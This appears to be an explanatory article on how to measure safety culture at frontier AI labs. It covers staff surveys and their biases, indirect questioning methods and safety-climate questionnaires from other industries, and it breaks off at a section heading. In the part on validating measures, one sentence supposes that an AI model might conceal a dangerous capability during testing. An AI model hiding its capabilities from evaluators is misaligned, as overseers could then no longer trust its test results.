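# Measuring safety culture at AI labs: surveys, behaviour and kept promises

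## What safety culture is and what it would mean to measure it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The idea comes from nuclear power and later spread to aviation, rail, petrochemicals and health care. It has now spread to frontier AI developers, or labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies say that safety comes first, and regulators, investors and the public want to know how far that is true.

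Staff are the obvious people to ask about a lab's safety culture. They know more than any outsider about which tests run late, who wins arguments about release dates, and what happens afterwards to people who object. But they also have more reason than anyone to describe the lab favourably, because their pay, shares and friendships depend on it, as does their belief that they would not work somewhere reckless. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's group look good "social desirability bias". Methods for measuring safety culture differ largely in how they deal with staff's interest in the answer.

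### Culture and climate

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in the Soviet Union exploded during a test of a turbogenerator. The operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which slow the reaction, and switched off some of the safety systems. The phrase "safety culture" first appeared a few months later in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The agency's expert advisers traced the root cause to the "human element". They concluded that formal procedures were not enough and that a plant also had to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture", a term they did not define.

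The same advisory group defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Strictly, this defines a good safety culture, so a careless plant would have none. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, is uneasy about this because people who study culture more broadly try to describe it without judging it, and everyone wants to judge safety. For measurement, it works better to use the term neutrally, so that every lab has a safety culture and the task is to find out what kind it is.

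The IAEA's advisers expected everyone in the nuclear business to respond to their account of a good safety culture by saying, "But this is what we do already". They therefore proposed looking for tangible signs that an observer could use to test the intangible attitudes underneath. They also added a long list of questions for organizations to ask themselves, and warned against treating it as a yes-or-no checklist.

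Safety climate is a narrower and slightly older idea than safety culture. It means what staff perceive, at a given time, about the priority safety really gets, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the term in 1980 in a study of Israeli manufacturing. He defined it as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments" (quoted in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*), where "molar" means taken as a whole. A new manager might change the climate within months, while the culture would normally take longer to change. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and their exact relation is still disputed.

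### Three levels, and what a questionnaire reaches

The usual way to organize the two ideas comes from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, whose *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) sorts the elements of a culture into three levels by how visible they are to an observer.

Schein calls the surface level of a culture its artifacts, meaning everything a visitor can see or hear, from organization charts and meetings to the list of values on the wall. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but Egyptian pyramids were tombs while Maya pyramids were also temples, and nobody could learn that from their shape. A safety review before the release of an AI model is also an artifact. Two labs might hold identical review meetings, but at one the meeting could stop a release, while at the other it only recorded a decision that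 executives had already made.

The level below artifacts is stated values, which Schein calls "espoused" values. These are what members say the organization stands for. Schein warns that they may be rationalizations, or hopes for the future. Hewlett-Packard praised teamwork and consensus in its company philosophy, "The HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

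The deepest level of culture consists of assumptions that people no longer notice they hold. In Schein's example of how they form, a manager in a young firm with falling sales proposes more advertising. At first this is only one person's opinion, but if the group repeatedly tries advertising and sales recover each time, members forget that anyone ever doubted it and find any other course hard to imagine. The same process could produce a harmful assumption at an AI lab. A company that had several times released a model with some tests unfinished, and had come to no harm, might end up assuming that unfinished tests do not matter, although nobody had ever argued for that.

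Guldenmund, who applied this scheme to safety, concludes that questionnaires provide "espoused values at best". Respondents write what they are willing to say, and they cannot report assumptions they do not know they have. Even a candid answer can mislead. In a 2004 study that Guldenmund describes, communication about safety scored highest of all the factors in the questionnaire. The researchers took this for a good sign until they interviewed the workers, who had meant that there was too much talk about safety and that they were fed up with it.

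Zohar's school is more hopeful about questionnaires because it holds that employees can work out a company's real priorities. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, observe that management in nearly every company adopts a formal policy of putting safety above profit. The policy wins the company legitimacy, and implementing it only in part protects daily operations from the cost. Organization researchers call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. Employees learn the real priorities by watching which one their supervisor chooses when safety and production conflict. For the same reason, Zohar and Luria (2005) hold that researchers should look for a workplace's true priorities in its enacted policies rather than its formally declared ones.

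If that is right, a questionnaire can reach a little below the second level, provided that researchers ask staff what they have seen happen. Guldenmund's objection is very strong against an item such as "Safety is a core value here", but weaker against "The last time a safety test threatened a deadline, the deadline moved", because the second item is about a specific event. Respondents may still slant their answers about that event.

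### One question, and three things it is not

All this suggests measuring something narrower than "culture" in general, namely what the organization does when safety means losing time, money or position. When the safe course requires no such sacrifice, careful and careless companies behave alike, so an observer can't tell them apart. The IAEA's advisers included the same test in their description of a sound safety policy, which gives safety the utmost priority, if necessary over production and project schedules. At an AI lab, the occasions to observe would include holding back a finished model while testers complete their work, or letting a competitor release first. Schein's advice on reaching the deepest level of culture, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, is to find conflicts between what people do and what the organization says it values, and then to ask what drives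 the behaviour.

Some experimental evidence supports choosing this target. Zohar and Polachek randomly divided the supervisors in one company into two groups. Supervisors in the first group had two feedback sessions, based on their own workers' reports, about how they combined safety and productivity in everyday conversation. The control group had none. Afterwards, the first group's workers reported a better safety climate on a questionnaire, and their units scored higher on safety audits. Neither measure improved in the control group. The audits were measured independently of the questionnaire, so they provide evidence beyond the workers' opinions, though they don't measure accident rates.

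Safety culture is easy to confuse with how worried staff are about AI. In a review of the safety climate literature, Guldenmund distinguishes descriptions of an organization's practices from feelings about them, but concedes that the two are hard to separate. "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" expresses a belief about the technology, while "My manager delayed a launch last year because of a failed test" describes the employer. A lab's staff might be deeply worried and still release every model on schedule, and some of them may have joined because they were worried.

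Safety culture is also different from the technical safety of a model. A careless lab can release a harmless model by luck, and a careful one can miss a flaw. Chernobyl shows how culture and technical safety differ and how they are connected. In 1992, the IAEA's advisers reassessed the accident and moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. Its control rods could at first speed up the reaction when they entered the core from a fully withdrawn position. Engineers had discovered this design fault at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief design engineer had told the other plants and announced changes, but the changes were never made. That inaction was a failure of safety culture, which the advisers found deficient throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which deals with AI systems, calls culture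 "a permitting frame", which makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one but does not itself fly the plane.

The third confusion is between safety culture and the quality of written policies. The IAEA's advisers noted that Soviet regulations already contained many elements of a good safety culture, but that nobody enforced them. The AI counterpart is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, under names such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework".

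Stelling and colleagues think a lab's safety framework should be built around if-then rules. The lab picks a measurable sign of danger and sets a threshold for it. It then says in advance how strong its protections must be once a model crosses that threshold, and commits to pausing development or deployment if it cannot make them that strong. Existing frameworks are looser. Most of them use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

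These frameworks have nevertheless acquired some legal weight. A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

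A framework is still only a document, which in Schein's terms makes it an artifact that records stated values. Stelling and colleagues note as a limitation of their study that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. The AI Safety Index, a public scorecard of AI companies, says that it may undervalue culture.

### What a good measure would have to do

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing has changed. A survey that rates a team at 80 out of 100 on Monday and 50 on Thursday, after two uneventful days, is unreliable. Reliability is necessary but not sufficient, since a survey in which everybody ticks "strongly agree" every year is reliable but may be worthless.

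The harder requirement is predictive validity, which is how well a measure forecasts the outcome it is meant to track. A climate questionnaire has it if, for instance, the factories that score low in January have more injuries by December. In a review first published in 2000, Guldenmund found that very few researchers had reported any such evidence, and that most of the work had shown no more than face validity, meaning that the questions looked sensible. By 2014, Zohar and Polachek could cite several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) in which safety climate predicted safety performance and injuries at least as well as any other known risk indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. Guldenmund was less enthusiastic when he later reviewed comparisons between questionnaires and outside data. He judged that some succeeded, some did moderately well and some were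 "somewhat futile".

Safety specialists also distinguish leading indicators, measured before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which count harm that has already occurred. The number of overdue equipment inspections is a leading indicator, and last year's injury count is a lagging one. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) specifies that safety climate can serve as a leading indicator only when researchers link current climate to later outcomes. Comparing today's survey with last year's accidents is a weaker test, because an accident may change how people answer.

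Lagging indicators such as injury counts depend on people reporting injuries, so they are less solid than they seem. Beus, in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, cites a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. Because those are symptoms of a poor safety culture, the official count may be lowest where the culture is worst, and a researcher who used that count to validate a questionnaire could reject a good one.

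Measures of safety culture are also harder to check at frontier AI labs because there are few accidents to compare them with. Researchers can test climate questionnaires in ordinary industry because there are many workplaces and injuries are common. Beus reports more than four million nonfatal work injuries in the United States in 2007 alone. By contrast, a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks, and they have had only a handful of serious incidents, so a correlation between survey scores and later harm would prove very little, whether it was positive or negative.

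Waiting for more data is risky. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries improved their practices by learning from repeated accidents, but that some feared harms from AI, such as a biological weapon made with its help or the loss of control over an autonomous system, could be irreversible or global. Capabilities also change quickly, so a clean record with last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. And a model might conceal a dangerous capability during testing, in which case its record would look clean even though the model was dangerous.

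That leaves two ways to check a measure of a lab's safety culture. Researchers can use a questionnaire that has predicted accidents in factories and assume that it also works at AI labs, even though the factory workers who answer it are often the ones who get hurt, while an AI lab's mistakes would mostly hurt people outside the company. Or they can compare the measure with behaviour short of an accident, such as whether a lab delayed a release when its own test results warranted a delay.

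## Why staff give the expected answer, and survey designs that reduce it

A safety-culture survey asks people to report on the organization that pays them. Some staff will adjust their answers to please a manager, and others will sincerely believe something flattering but false. The people with the worst experiences may have left before the survey began. Employers usually respond by promising anonymity, which reduces the pressure to please a manager but doesn't correct sincere mistakes or reach people who have left.

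### Where the distortion comes from

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between social desirability bias caused by fear of material consequences, such as losing a job, by the wish to look good to other people, and by the wish to look good to oneself. Surveys of AI labs also have to account for staff who own shares in the company, the absence of former staff, and the effects of question wording.

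People want to impress a listener even when the listener has no power over them. During Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web, where there was no interviewer. Making a survey anonymous and removing the interviewer both help reduce this effect.

Anonymity is meant to remove the fear of being identified. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question produces sensitivity bias only when four conditions hold. The respondent has an audience in mind, thinks that this audience could at least roughly infer the answer, believes that it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. An employee can easily meet all four if she thinks of her director, suspects that the director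 could recognize her answers, knows what the director would like to hear, and worries about her next performance review. Anonymity removes the second condition only if she believes that her answers are anonymous.

Staff have some reason to doubt that a survey is anonymous, because its background questions can identify them. Postcode, gender and date of birth are together enough to single out 87% of Americans, according to research that Bursztyn's team cites. If a lab of 1,000 people asks respondents for their team (one of 20), grade (one of five) and office (one of three), there are 300 possible combinations, with an average of about three people in each.

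Staff who own shares in the lab could lose money if a survey result embarrasses it, so anonymity does not remove their incentive to give false answers. That incentive is weak, since one answer among 200 moves the result by half a percentage point. But owning shares also gives staff a reason to think well of the lab, and this bias is harder to correct.

People who have convinced themselves of a favourable view will report it under any conditions. An engineer whose team cut its tests short may have decided afterwards that the missing tests were redundant. In Blair's scheme she is her own audience, so no privacy technique can hide her answer from that audience. Bursztyn and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the indirect methods described below.

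A survey of current staff leaves out people who quit or never joined because they distrusted the lab, which raises the measured level of trust. Suppose that 600 of a lab's 1,000 staff trust its leadership on safety and 400 do not. Over a year, 10% of those who trust it and 40% of those who don't resign. Of the 780 who remain, 540 trust the leadership, so the share has risen from 60% to 69% although nobody has changed their mind. Safety-climate researchers check statistically whether colleagues agree, but this doesn't detect the bias, because people who stayed for the same reasons may well agree. Surveying former staff partly corrects for it, though some of them will have grievances unrelated to safety.

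The wording of a question and its answer options affects how much people admit. At a conference of behavioural researchers, 133 people answered questions about 25 questionable research practices, such as dropping inconvenient data. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to 3.8 practices on average. Those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Many people in the yes-or-no group who had done something once or twice probably answered "no". A lab that asks "Do you skip safety tests?" could miss occasional skipping for the same reason. Researchers also try opening with a forgiving remark, such as "Teams under pressure vary in how much testing they finish". Bursztyn and colleagues judge the evidence for this mixed, and advise keeping such remarks under 25 words to avoid drawing attention to the sensitive point.

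### How large the bias can be at work

The best workplace evidence comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, telephoned workers at two of its plants and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. For a randomly chosen group, they recorded the answers as given. For the other workers, a computer program randomly switched some "no" answers to "yes", so if a supervisor saw a "yes", the worker could blame the program. Because the researchers knew how often the program switched answers, they could subtract the false reports from the total. They call this method hard garbling.

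VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) reports a final sample of 2,245 workers. Under direct questions, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment, compared with 13.6%, 5.7% and 7.7% under hard garbling. If the garbled figures are right, direct questions missed about a quarter of the threats and about three quarters of the physical and sexual harassment. No independent record confirms the garbled figures, and garbling can also protect a worker who makes a false report out of a grudge. Workers seem to have trusted the garbling more than they trusted reassurance. The researchers had promised everyone confidentiality, and neither leaving out the question about the supervisor's name nor spending extra time building trust on the telephone made much difference.

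When researchers can check answers against individual records, the size of the bias varies widely. Bursztyn's team reports that 85% of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly, while Norwegians' statements about whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time. Blair and colleagues pooled 30 years of studies comparing direct questions with the list method described below. They put the typical bias at under 10 percentage points and found almost none in questions about prejudice. Much of that research concerns politics, where people often risk little by answering honestly.

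So a lab's staff would have little reason to misreport how many safety meetings they attend, but far more reason to deny signing off a test they knew was incomplete.

### The people who do not answer

Honest answers can also mislead if too few people give them. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 staff fill in a survey, and 140 of them (70%) say they can raise safety concerns without harm to themselves. The true share among all staff could be anywhere from 14%, if the other 800 would all have said no, to 94%, if they would all have said yes. The answers alone cannot narrow that range. In general, if a share *r* of staff respond and a share *s* of those say yes, the true share lies between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*), so the width of the range is the share of staff who did not respond.

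A company announcing this result would be more likely to quote a margin of error of about six points either way, giving 64% to 76%. That margin covers only the chance error in a random sample, but these 200 people chose to respond. Frightened staff may have deleted the invitation, but so may contented staff with nothing to complain about, which makes it hard to know even whether the result is too high or too low. Every voluntary survey has this weakness, including the one that the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders with concerns, has run among lab staff.

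To narrow the range, the researcher has to assume something about the people who didn't respond, and should state the assumption. If between 40% and 70% of them would have said yes, the true share for the whole lab is between 46% and 70%. The researcher can replace the assumption with evidence by drawing a random sample of 50 nonrespondents and working hard to reach them. Pressing every nonrespondent to answer is riskier. According to *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (2020), extraordinary efforts to raise the response rate may increase the total error, because reluctant people sometimes give false answers to get the survey over with.

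Why people don't respond matters as well as how many don't. Boudreau and colleagues reached 61% of their garment workers, which leaves a worst-case range of 39 percentage points. But nearly all the missing workers were people they could not reach by telephone, so fear of the questions is unlikely to explain many of the missing responses.

### Anonymity that staff can check

The staff who most need anonymity are the least likely to trust an employer's promise of it, so a better survey lets them verify it. An outside body creates one random code for each employee, and staff draw the codes blind, so nobody knows who holds which code. Each respondent enters a code from a personal device. The server accepts each code only once, which shows that the respondent works at the lab and has not already answered, but no list connects codes to names. The outside body publishes results only for groups of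 some minimum size, such as ten people. It also lets staff inspect the software, which many engineers at AI labs are able to do.

Free-text comments are the weak point of any anonymous survey, since a colleague may recognize a turn of phrase or a story that only one person could tell. Bursztyn and colleagues note that heavily emphasizing anonymity can also backfire, because it may suggest that a question is dangerous and put people on their guard.

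### Randomized response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a stronger protection: letting chance decide which question each person answers, so that even the person collecting the answer cannot tell what it means. In an example from *Do they really wash their hands?*, a student spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. It selects either "Have you ever used a cheat sheet during an exam?" or the same question with "never" in place of "ever". The student answers yes or no without revealing which question came up.

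At an AI lab, the two statements might be "I have seen someone shorten a safety test to meet a release date" and "I have not seen" it. The spinner picks the incriminating statement with probability *p* and its opposite with probability 1 − *p*. If π is the true share of staff who have seen such a thing, the expected share λ who answer "true" is

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

The researcher observes λ, knows *p*, and solves for π. Warner's estimator and its variance, for *n* respondents, are

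π̂ = (λ̂ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(2*p* − 1)²]

The term π(1 − π)/*n* is the sampling error of a direct question, and the rest is the error added by the spinner. The method fails if *p* is exactly one half, because then half of all answers are "true" whatever staff have seen. *A Shiny Application for Conducting Electronic Surveys Using Randomized Response Techniques* (2021) also states this restriction.

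The spinner makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 respondents, a true share of 30% and *p* = 0.7, an average of 42% will answer "true", and the formula converts this back to (0.42 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.30. The standard error is 8.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.2 for a direct question answered honestly, so an estimate could easily fall anywhere between 13% and 47%. The lab would need about 1,450 respondents to match the precision of 200 honest direct answers.

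A higher *p* makes the estimate more precise but protects people less. Suppose a manager knows that 30% of staff have seen a shortened test and learns that one employee answered "true". With *p* = 0.7, the chance that this employee has seen one rises from 30% to 50%. With *p* = 0.9, it rises to 79%, though the standard error falls to 4.2 points.

A newer variant, the crosswise model, needs no spinner. The respondent reads a sensitive statement and a harmless one that is true for a known share of people, such as "My mother was born in January or February", and says only whether the two answers are the same or different. Researchers then apply Warner's formula, using that known share in place of the spinner's probability.

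Both versions depend on people understanding the instructions, following them and trusting that their answers are protected. In one set of experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, more than 79% of respondents said they had fully understood the procedure, but fewer than 23% believed it made them completely anonymous. Hard garbling avoids part of this problem because respondents answer an ordinary question and the computer adds the noise. It is also more precise. If the program switches 20% of "no" answers to "yes", the standard error in the example above is about 4.4 points, although a recorded "yes" would then be genuine 68% of the time.

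### The list experiment

The list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. Researchers split the staff at random into two groups and give one group a list of harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", "I have changed teams this year", "I have given a talk outside the company" and "I have worked from abroad". The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement, "I have seen a safety test shortened". Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them. If the average is 1.5 for the short list and 1.8 for the long one, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30% of staff have seen a shortened test.

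Anyone to whom every statement applies loses this protection, because an answer of "five" reveals that the sensitive one applies. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person. They must also assume that adding the sensitive statement does not affect how people count the others, and that people count honestly.

The harmless statements add a lot of random variation. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro's *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* used a list with 1,352 Mississippi voters and produced an estimate of 43.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 57%. With 200 respondents, the same design's interval would extend about 34 points in each direction. Lu and Traunmüller (2026) suggest making list estimates more precise by combining them with prior information, including answers to direct questions.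 This helps less if the direct answers are biased.

The methods compare as follows for a lab with 200 respondents and a true share of 30%. The figure for the list method assumes answers vary as much as they did in Mississippi.

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% range around a true 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 3.2 | 24% to 36% |
| Hard garbling, 20% of "no" answers switched | 4.4 | 21% to 39% |
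| Warner's method, *p* = 0.7 | 8.7 | 13% to 47% |
| List experiment | about 17 | 0% to 64% |

An indirect method is worth using only if it removes more bias than it adds noise. Blair and colleagues conclude that, at the sample sizes researchers typically use, list experiments are far less accurate overall than direct questions, even when the list removes the bias completely.

### The Bayesian truth serum

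Economists often pay people for accurate answers, but this requires knowing the right answer. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is a scoring rule meant for questions where the right answer is unknown. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how colleagues will answer it. Respondents score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

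Suppose 30% of staff say they have seen a shortened safety test, but the typical prediction was 20%. A "yes" scores the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, which is 0.41, and a "no" scores the logarithm of 0.70/0.80, which is −0.13. The score also rewards accurate predictions.

Honest answers should be rewarded because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who has seen a shortened test will usually think such tests are more common than her colleagues do. She will therefore think "yes" is likely to be more common than the group predicts, which would earn it a reward. This only works if she expects most of her colleagues to answer honestly. If everyone else at her lab repeats the official line, and everyone predicts this, she has no reason to expect a reward for dissenting.

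The best-known trial, published in 2012, surveyed academic psychologists at major American universities about ten questionable research practices. Of the 5,964 who received it, 2,155 (36%) responded. The researchers promised every respondent a donation to charity. They told one randomly chosen group that its size would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by the scoring rule. This group received a link to the article that had introduced the rule, but was not shown the formula itself.

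The incentive raised admissions of some practices more than others. The share who said they had stopped collecting data early, once they had the result they wanted, rose from 15.6% to 22.5%. The share who had presented an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. Admissions of outright falsification rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though a difference that small could be chance. Admissions of failing to report all of a study's measurements, which most of those who did it considered acceptable, rose only from 63.4% to 66.5%. This is the pattern to expect if the incentive mainly affected answers that people were ashamed of, but the researchers had no record of what the psychologists had done.

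They also asked the psychologists how many colleagues had done each thing, and how many of those would admit it. From all the answers combined, they estimated the true rate of falsification at about 9%, five times the rate that people admitted. Much of that increase comes from guesses about colleagues, and people who distrust their competitors may guess too high.

The Bayesian truth serum can't correct for sincere self-deception. Psychologists who admitted to a practice mostly thought it was defensible. Their average rating was 1.7 on a scale from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible). If the survey had asked whether they had ever done anything improper, many could have said no in good faith.

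### Checks against known facts

Indirect methods can produce more admissions than direct questions because respondents are more honest or because they are confused. For decades, researchers judged these methods mainly by whether they produced more admissions.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, used a dice game to tell honest answers from confused ones. In one version, online workers in the United States privately predicted the roll of a die and won two dollars if they said they had been right. Only one in six should have won, and the surplus of winners implied that about 25% of players had cheated. A few minutes later, the researchers asked players whether they had reported honestly. Under direct questioning, only 10% of the cheats admitted it, and two versions of randomized response did no better. Under the crosswise model, nearly 30% of the cheats admitted it, but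 the method also classed about 11% of honest players as cheats, and its overall accuracy was no higher than that of the direct question. Its estimate that about 15% of players had cheated was still the closest to the true figure, so a comparison of totals alone would have ranked it best.

Careless answers alone can produce this result. After the correction, the crosswise model counts, on average, half of the people who tick "same" or "different" at random as wrongdoers. If 5% of a lab's staff have really hidden a failed test and 20% of respondents tick at random, the estimate is 14%, almost three times the true rate. The error would be largest for the rarest and most serious acts. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) reports that researchers consider the crosswise model more prone to random answers than other designs of this type.

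Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, compared direct questions, a list experiment, randomized response and the Bayesian truth serum on about 3,400 Ugandan entrepreneurs whose tax records they could see. The four methods gave very different estimates of how many had failed to comply with tax rules, but were almost equally accurate. The indirect methods produced fewer lies but more mistakes, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Making the task slightly more complex greatly increased error.

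The main evidence in favour comes from Mississippi, where Rosenfeld and colleagues asked people who had voted in the 2011 election about a measure to define life as beginning at conception. In the counties they sampled, 65.3% of voters had opposed it, but only 30% of respondents said so when asked directly, and nearly 20% would not or could not say. The list experiment closed part of the gap, and randomized response closed nearly all of it. The researchers gave respondents a practice round, which may have helped. They could check only county totals, however, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Some respondents may also not have flipped their coins as instructed, since 65% of those who reported the practice toss said heads. Allowing for people who said "heads" without flipping lowered the randomized response estimate to 55%, still much closer to the truth than the direct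 answers.

Other trials have been less encouraging. *Estimating Tax Evasion in Europe* (Saulītis, 2025) used a list experiment to measure undeclared work in Latvia, Italy and Denmark and got no higher estimates than from direct questions. *Handle with Care* (Jerke, Johann and colleagues, 2020) tried both a list experiment and the crosswise model in a large survey on misconduct at work among academics, who are used to complicated instructions. It advised other researchers to avoid both methods or at least use them carefully.

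Better instructions might make the crosswise model more accurate for a workforce like an AI lab's. Results from Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020), in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*, suggest that longer instructions with comprehension checks reduce false positives among highly educated people. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, told some of their 1,946 student respondents to make themselves look good. This badly distorted answers to direct questions but left the crosswise estimates unchanged.

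Based on this evidence, a lab with a few hundred respondents would do best to ask most questions directly, under anonymity that staff can verify. Hard garbling is worth trying on the few questions where an honest answer could end a career, because it adds modest noise and respondents don't have to follow a procedure they might misunderstand. It still needs to be checked against individual records.

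### Asking what happened

The simplest remedy is to ask about specific recent events rather than general attitudes. A question such as "In the past six months, did the lab release a model before a planned safety test had finished?" concerns an event that other people saw and documents may record.

People still lie when a question is specific. The Mississippi voters were asked about one named ballot measure, and the dice players about something they had done minutes earlier. In a second version of the dice game, players won by rolling a six on a digital die, so they could see that the researchers might have recorded the roll. About 70% of the cheats in that version admitted it when asked directly, compared with 10% when the prediction had been private. Höglinger and Jann attribute the difference to the risk of detection, but part of it may reflect who cheated, since only about 5% of players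 cheated when their rolls might be recorded. Even so, an event question probably works best when respondents know that a record exists.

It also helps to ask people what they have witnessed rather than what they have done or suffered. In a separate survey of Bangladeshi garment workers that Boudreau and colleagues cite, 20% said they had seen physical harassment at work, but only 1% said they had experienced it. Some of that gap exists because one incident can have many witnesses. If one member of a ten-person team shortens a safety test, nine colleagues may truthfully report it, and a careless analyst would conclude that 90% of the team's tests were cut short. Asking for the month and project would let the analyst count incidents instead of witnesses, but it would also make respondents easier to identify. Asking for the quarter and department might be a reasonable compromise.

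Questions about events need an answer option for people who had nothing to observe. A researcher whose project had no deadline this year will truthfully report that no tests were shortened, and so will one whose manager postponed a deadline to protect the tests. A lab that counted these answers together would take credit for protecting tests that no deadline had threatened.

The main advantage of event questions is that an outside assessor can use them to measure the bias. Suppose the lab's records show that 30% of its staff worked on a release whose safety tests ran past the planned date, but only 12% of respondents say they did. Unless non-respondents differ greatly from respondents, the survey is missing about three fifths of such events, and the assessor should expect it to miss at least as large a share of the events that left no record.

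## Safety-climate questionnaires in high-hazard industries

Factories, building sites and nuclear plants have surveyed workers about safety for more than forty years. Researchers have often been able to compare the answers with injuries, breakdowns and inspectors' findings, so these industries are the best guide to what a survey of AI lab staff could achieve.

### From Zohar's factories to NOSACQ-50

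Dov Zohar built the first safety-climate questionnaire for his 1980 study of Israeli manufacturing. According to *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* by Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), he drew on earlier research on safety at work, where he found recurring themes such as top managers' involvement in safety, the status of the safety officer and open communication between managers and workers. He turned the themes into 40 items and surveyed workers in 20 companies. Workers in the same company tended to give similar answers, and safety inspectors rated safety programmes more highly at companies with higher scores.

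Other researchers then wrote their own questionnaires, which had little in common. Beus and three colleagues collected 29 of them for a 2010 review. The shortest had three items and the longest had 69. Some treated climate as a single quantity, while others divided it into as many as 12 dimensions. Researchers who used the same questionnaire in a new industry usually failed to find the same dimensions.

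In 2003, a team from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden began developing NOSACQ-50, a questionnaire meant to work across countries and trades. It asks about perceptions of the workplace and leaves out personal attitudes. Earlier research suggested that attitude items attract more social desirability bias, and a review of 19 studies had found that perceptions predicted accidents better. Respondents therefore describe what they observe in their group, and many items begin "We who work here" where an older questionnaire might have used "I".

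The team began with 67 items, 41 of them about colleagues. They printed each of the 41 on a card and asked six people with no background in safety research to match the cards to written descriptions of the dimensions. On average, the six matched only 52% of the cards to the dimension the team had intended, and nobody placed the worst items correctly. The team rewrote, moved or dropped items that failed this test.

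They then surveyed 753 people in the construction industry across the five countries. The questionnaire mixed favourable statements with unfavourable ones, so anyone who ticked "agree" all the way down a page would contradict themselves. The team excluded 93 people for this. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items people answer alike, and found, for example, that "workers put safety first" and "workers do not accept risks" were almost the same dimension, so they merged the two.

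In a trial with 139 construction workers, some people seemed to be using "neither agree nor disagree" to mean "I don't know", so the team removed it and kept four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The drawback is that the questionnaire has no option for people who had nothing to observe.

The finished questionnaire has 22 items about managers and 28 about colleagues. The management items cover how highly managers prioritise safety, how far they involve workers in decisions, and whether they treat people fairly after an accident. The other items cover colleagues' commitment to safety, their tolerance of risk, how openly they discuss problems, and their faith in measures such as training and inspections. One item is "Management accepts employees here taking risks when the work schedule is tight", in the English version from Denmark's national research centre for the working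 environment (NFA, *Nordic occupational safety climate questionnaire*, 2019). By August 2026, NFA (2026) had counted more than 950 studies and 140,000 respondents.

The best-known hospital questionnaire is the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality released in 2004. Staff rate statements about, for example, whether colleagues hold mistakes against them and whether they feel free to question people with more authority. They also say how many incident reports they filed in the past year. Hospitals resemble AI labs more closely than factories do in that mistakes mostly harm people other than the staff who fill in the survey.

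### From individual answers to a group score

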